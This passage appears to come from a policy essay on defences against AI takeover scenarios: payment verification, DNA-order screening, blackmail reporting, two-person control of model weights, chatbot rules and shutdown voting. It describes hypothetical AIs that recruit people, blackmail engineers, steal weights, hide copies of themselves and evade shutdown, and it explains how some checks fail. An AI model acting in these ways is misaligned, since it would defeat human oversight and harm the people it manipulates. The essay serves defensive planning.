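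Sable's work as a freelancer also has a close human precedent. Christina Chapman kept laptops at her home in Arizona so that North Korean IT workers could appear to be in the United States. The workers used stolen identities to get jobs at more than 300 companies. Investigators caught Chapman only after the scheme had earned over $17 million, and a court sentenced her to eight and a half years in prison in 2025.

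Checking a request through a second channel works only if the person checking chooses the channel. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong doubted an email about a secret payment, but a video call with computer-generated versions of his colleagues reassured him, and he transferred about $25 million. Later that year, a Ferrari executive received a call from someone imitating his chief executive. He asked which book the chief executive had just recommended to him, and the caller hung up.

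Neither check would catch divided work, in which every order is genuine. Soares and Yudkowsky suggest in *If the story started later, would the world be better prepared?*, part of the online supplement to their book, that governments could require DNA laboratories to check that they aren't making anything known to be dangerous. Many companies already screen orders voluntarily. But in a test reported in 2024, MIT researchers used simple tricks to disguise orders for pieces of the 1918 flu virus, and 36 of 38 companies shipped them. A system that compared orders across companies would do better, though the companies would have to share confidential customer information.

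US rules already require people with security clearances to report attempts to blackmail them, and count it in their favor if they have taken steps to make themselves less vulnerable to pressure. An AI developer could similarly promise staff, for example, that nobody will lose their job over an affair they report. It is hard to tell how well this works, because victims who stay silent leave no record. California's law on advanced AI, in force since January 2026, protects certain employees who report serious dangers. It would help the whistleblower in *AI 2027* more than it would help a blackmailed engineer.

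Anthropic said in 2025 that it required two people to authorize access to its models' weights. It had also begun limiting how fast data could leave its systems, which would hinder thefts like those in both stories. The earlier two-person calculation shows how useful joint authorization can be when the two people judge separately. But in a 2024 case, having two authorized people gave no protection because the second was the attacker. Someone using the name Jia Tan had spent over two years winning the trust of the overworked maintainer of XZ Utils, a program in many Linux systems, while other accounts pressed the maintainer to share control. After gaining that control, Jia Tan added a hidden way into other people's computers, which an engineer discovered by chance while investigating a half-second delay.

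Since January 2026, another California law has required companion chatbots to tell users they are talking to an AI if users might otherwise be misled, and to remind children to take regular breaks. Warnings roughly halved an AI's persuasive effect in the political experiments described earlier, but GPT-4o's defenders already knew it was an AI. A rule against chatbots asking users for money, files or help carrying messages to other chatbots would address recruitment more directly.

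Skills can fade quickly once people rely on AI. In a 2025 study of four Polish clinics, doctors found precancerous growths in 28 percent of colonoscopies before they began using AI, but in only 22 percent of those they later performed without it. The study didn't assign doctors at random, so other changes may explain part of the drop. Regular practice is an obvious remedy. The US Naval Academy resumed teaching navigation by the stars in 2015, partly because an enemy might disable satellite navigation.

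Developers can already shut down their own systems, as OpenAI did several times in 2026. In 2024, California's legislature passed a bill requiring developers of the largest models to have that ability, but the governor vetoed it. People may not use the ability even when they have it. In *AI 2027*, officials agree to create an emergency shutdown system for data centers, yet two months later the committee keeps Agent-4 running. If keeping it running had required seven votes out of ten, the same votes would have stopped it. Such a rule would make false alarms more disruptive, and members who feared losing to China might vote differently if they knew the threshold.

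Blackmail hotlines, companion rules and most payment checks would do little to stop an AI that needs no human help. These measures are therefore most valuable before robots can replace technicians and factory workers. Better cybersecurity, which Soares and Yudkowsky also recommend, would remain useful for longer because an AI would have more difficulty hiding copies of itself. It would also help protect the shutdown system from the AI it is meant to stop.
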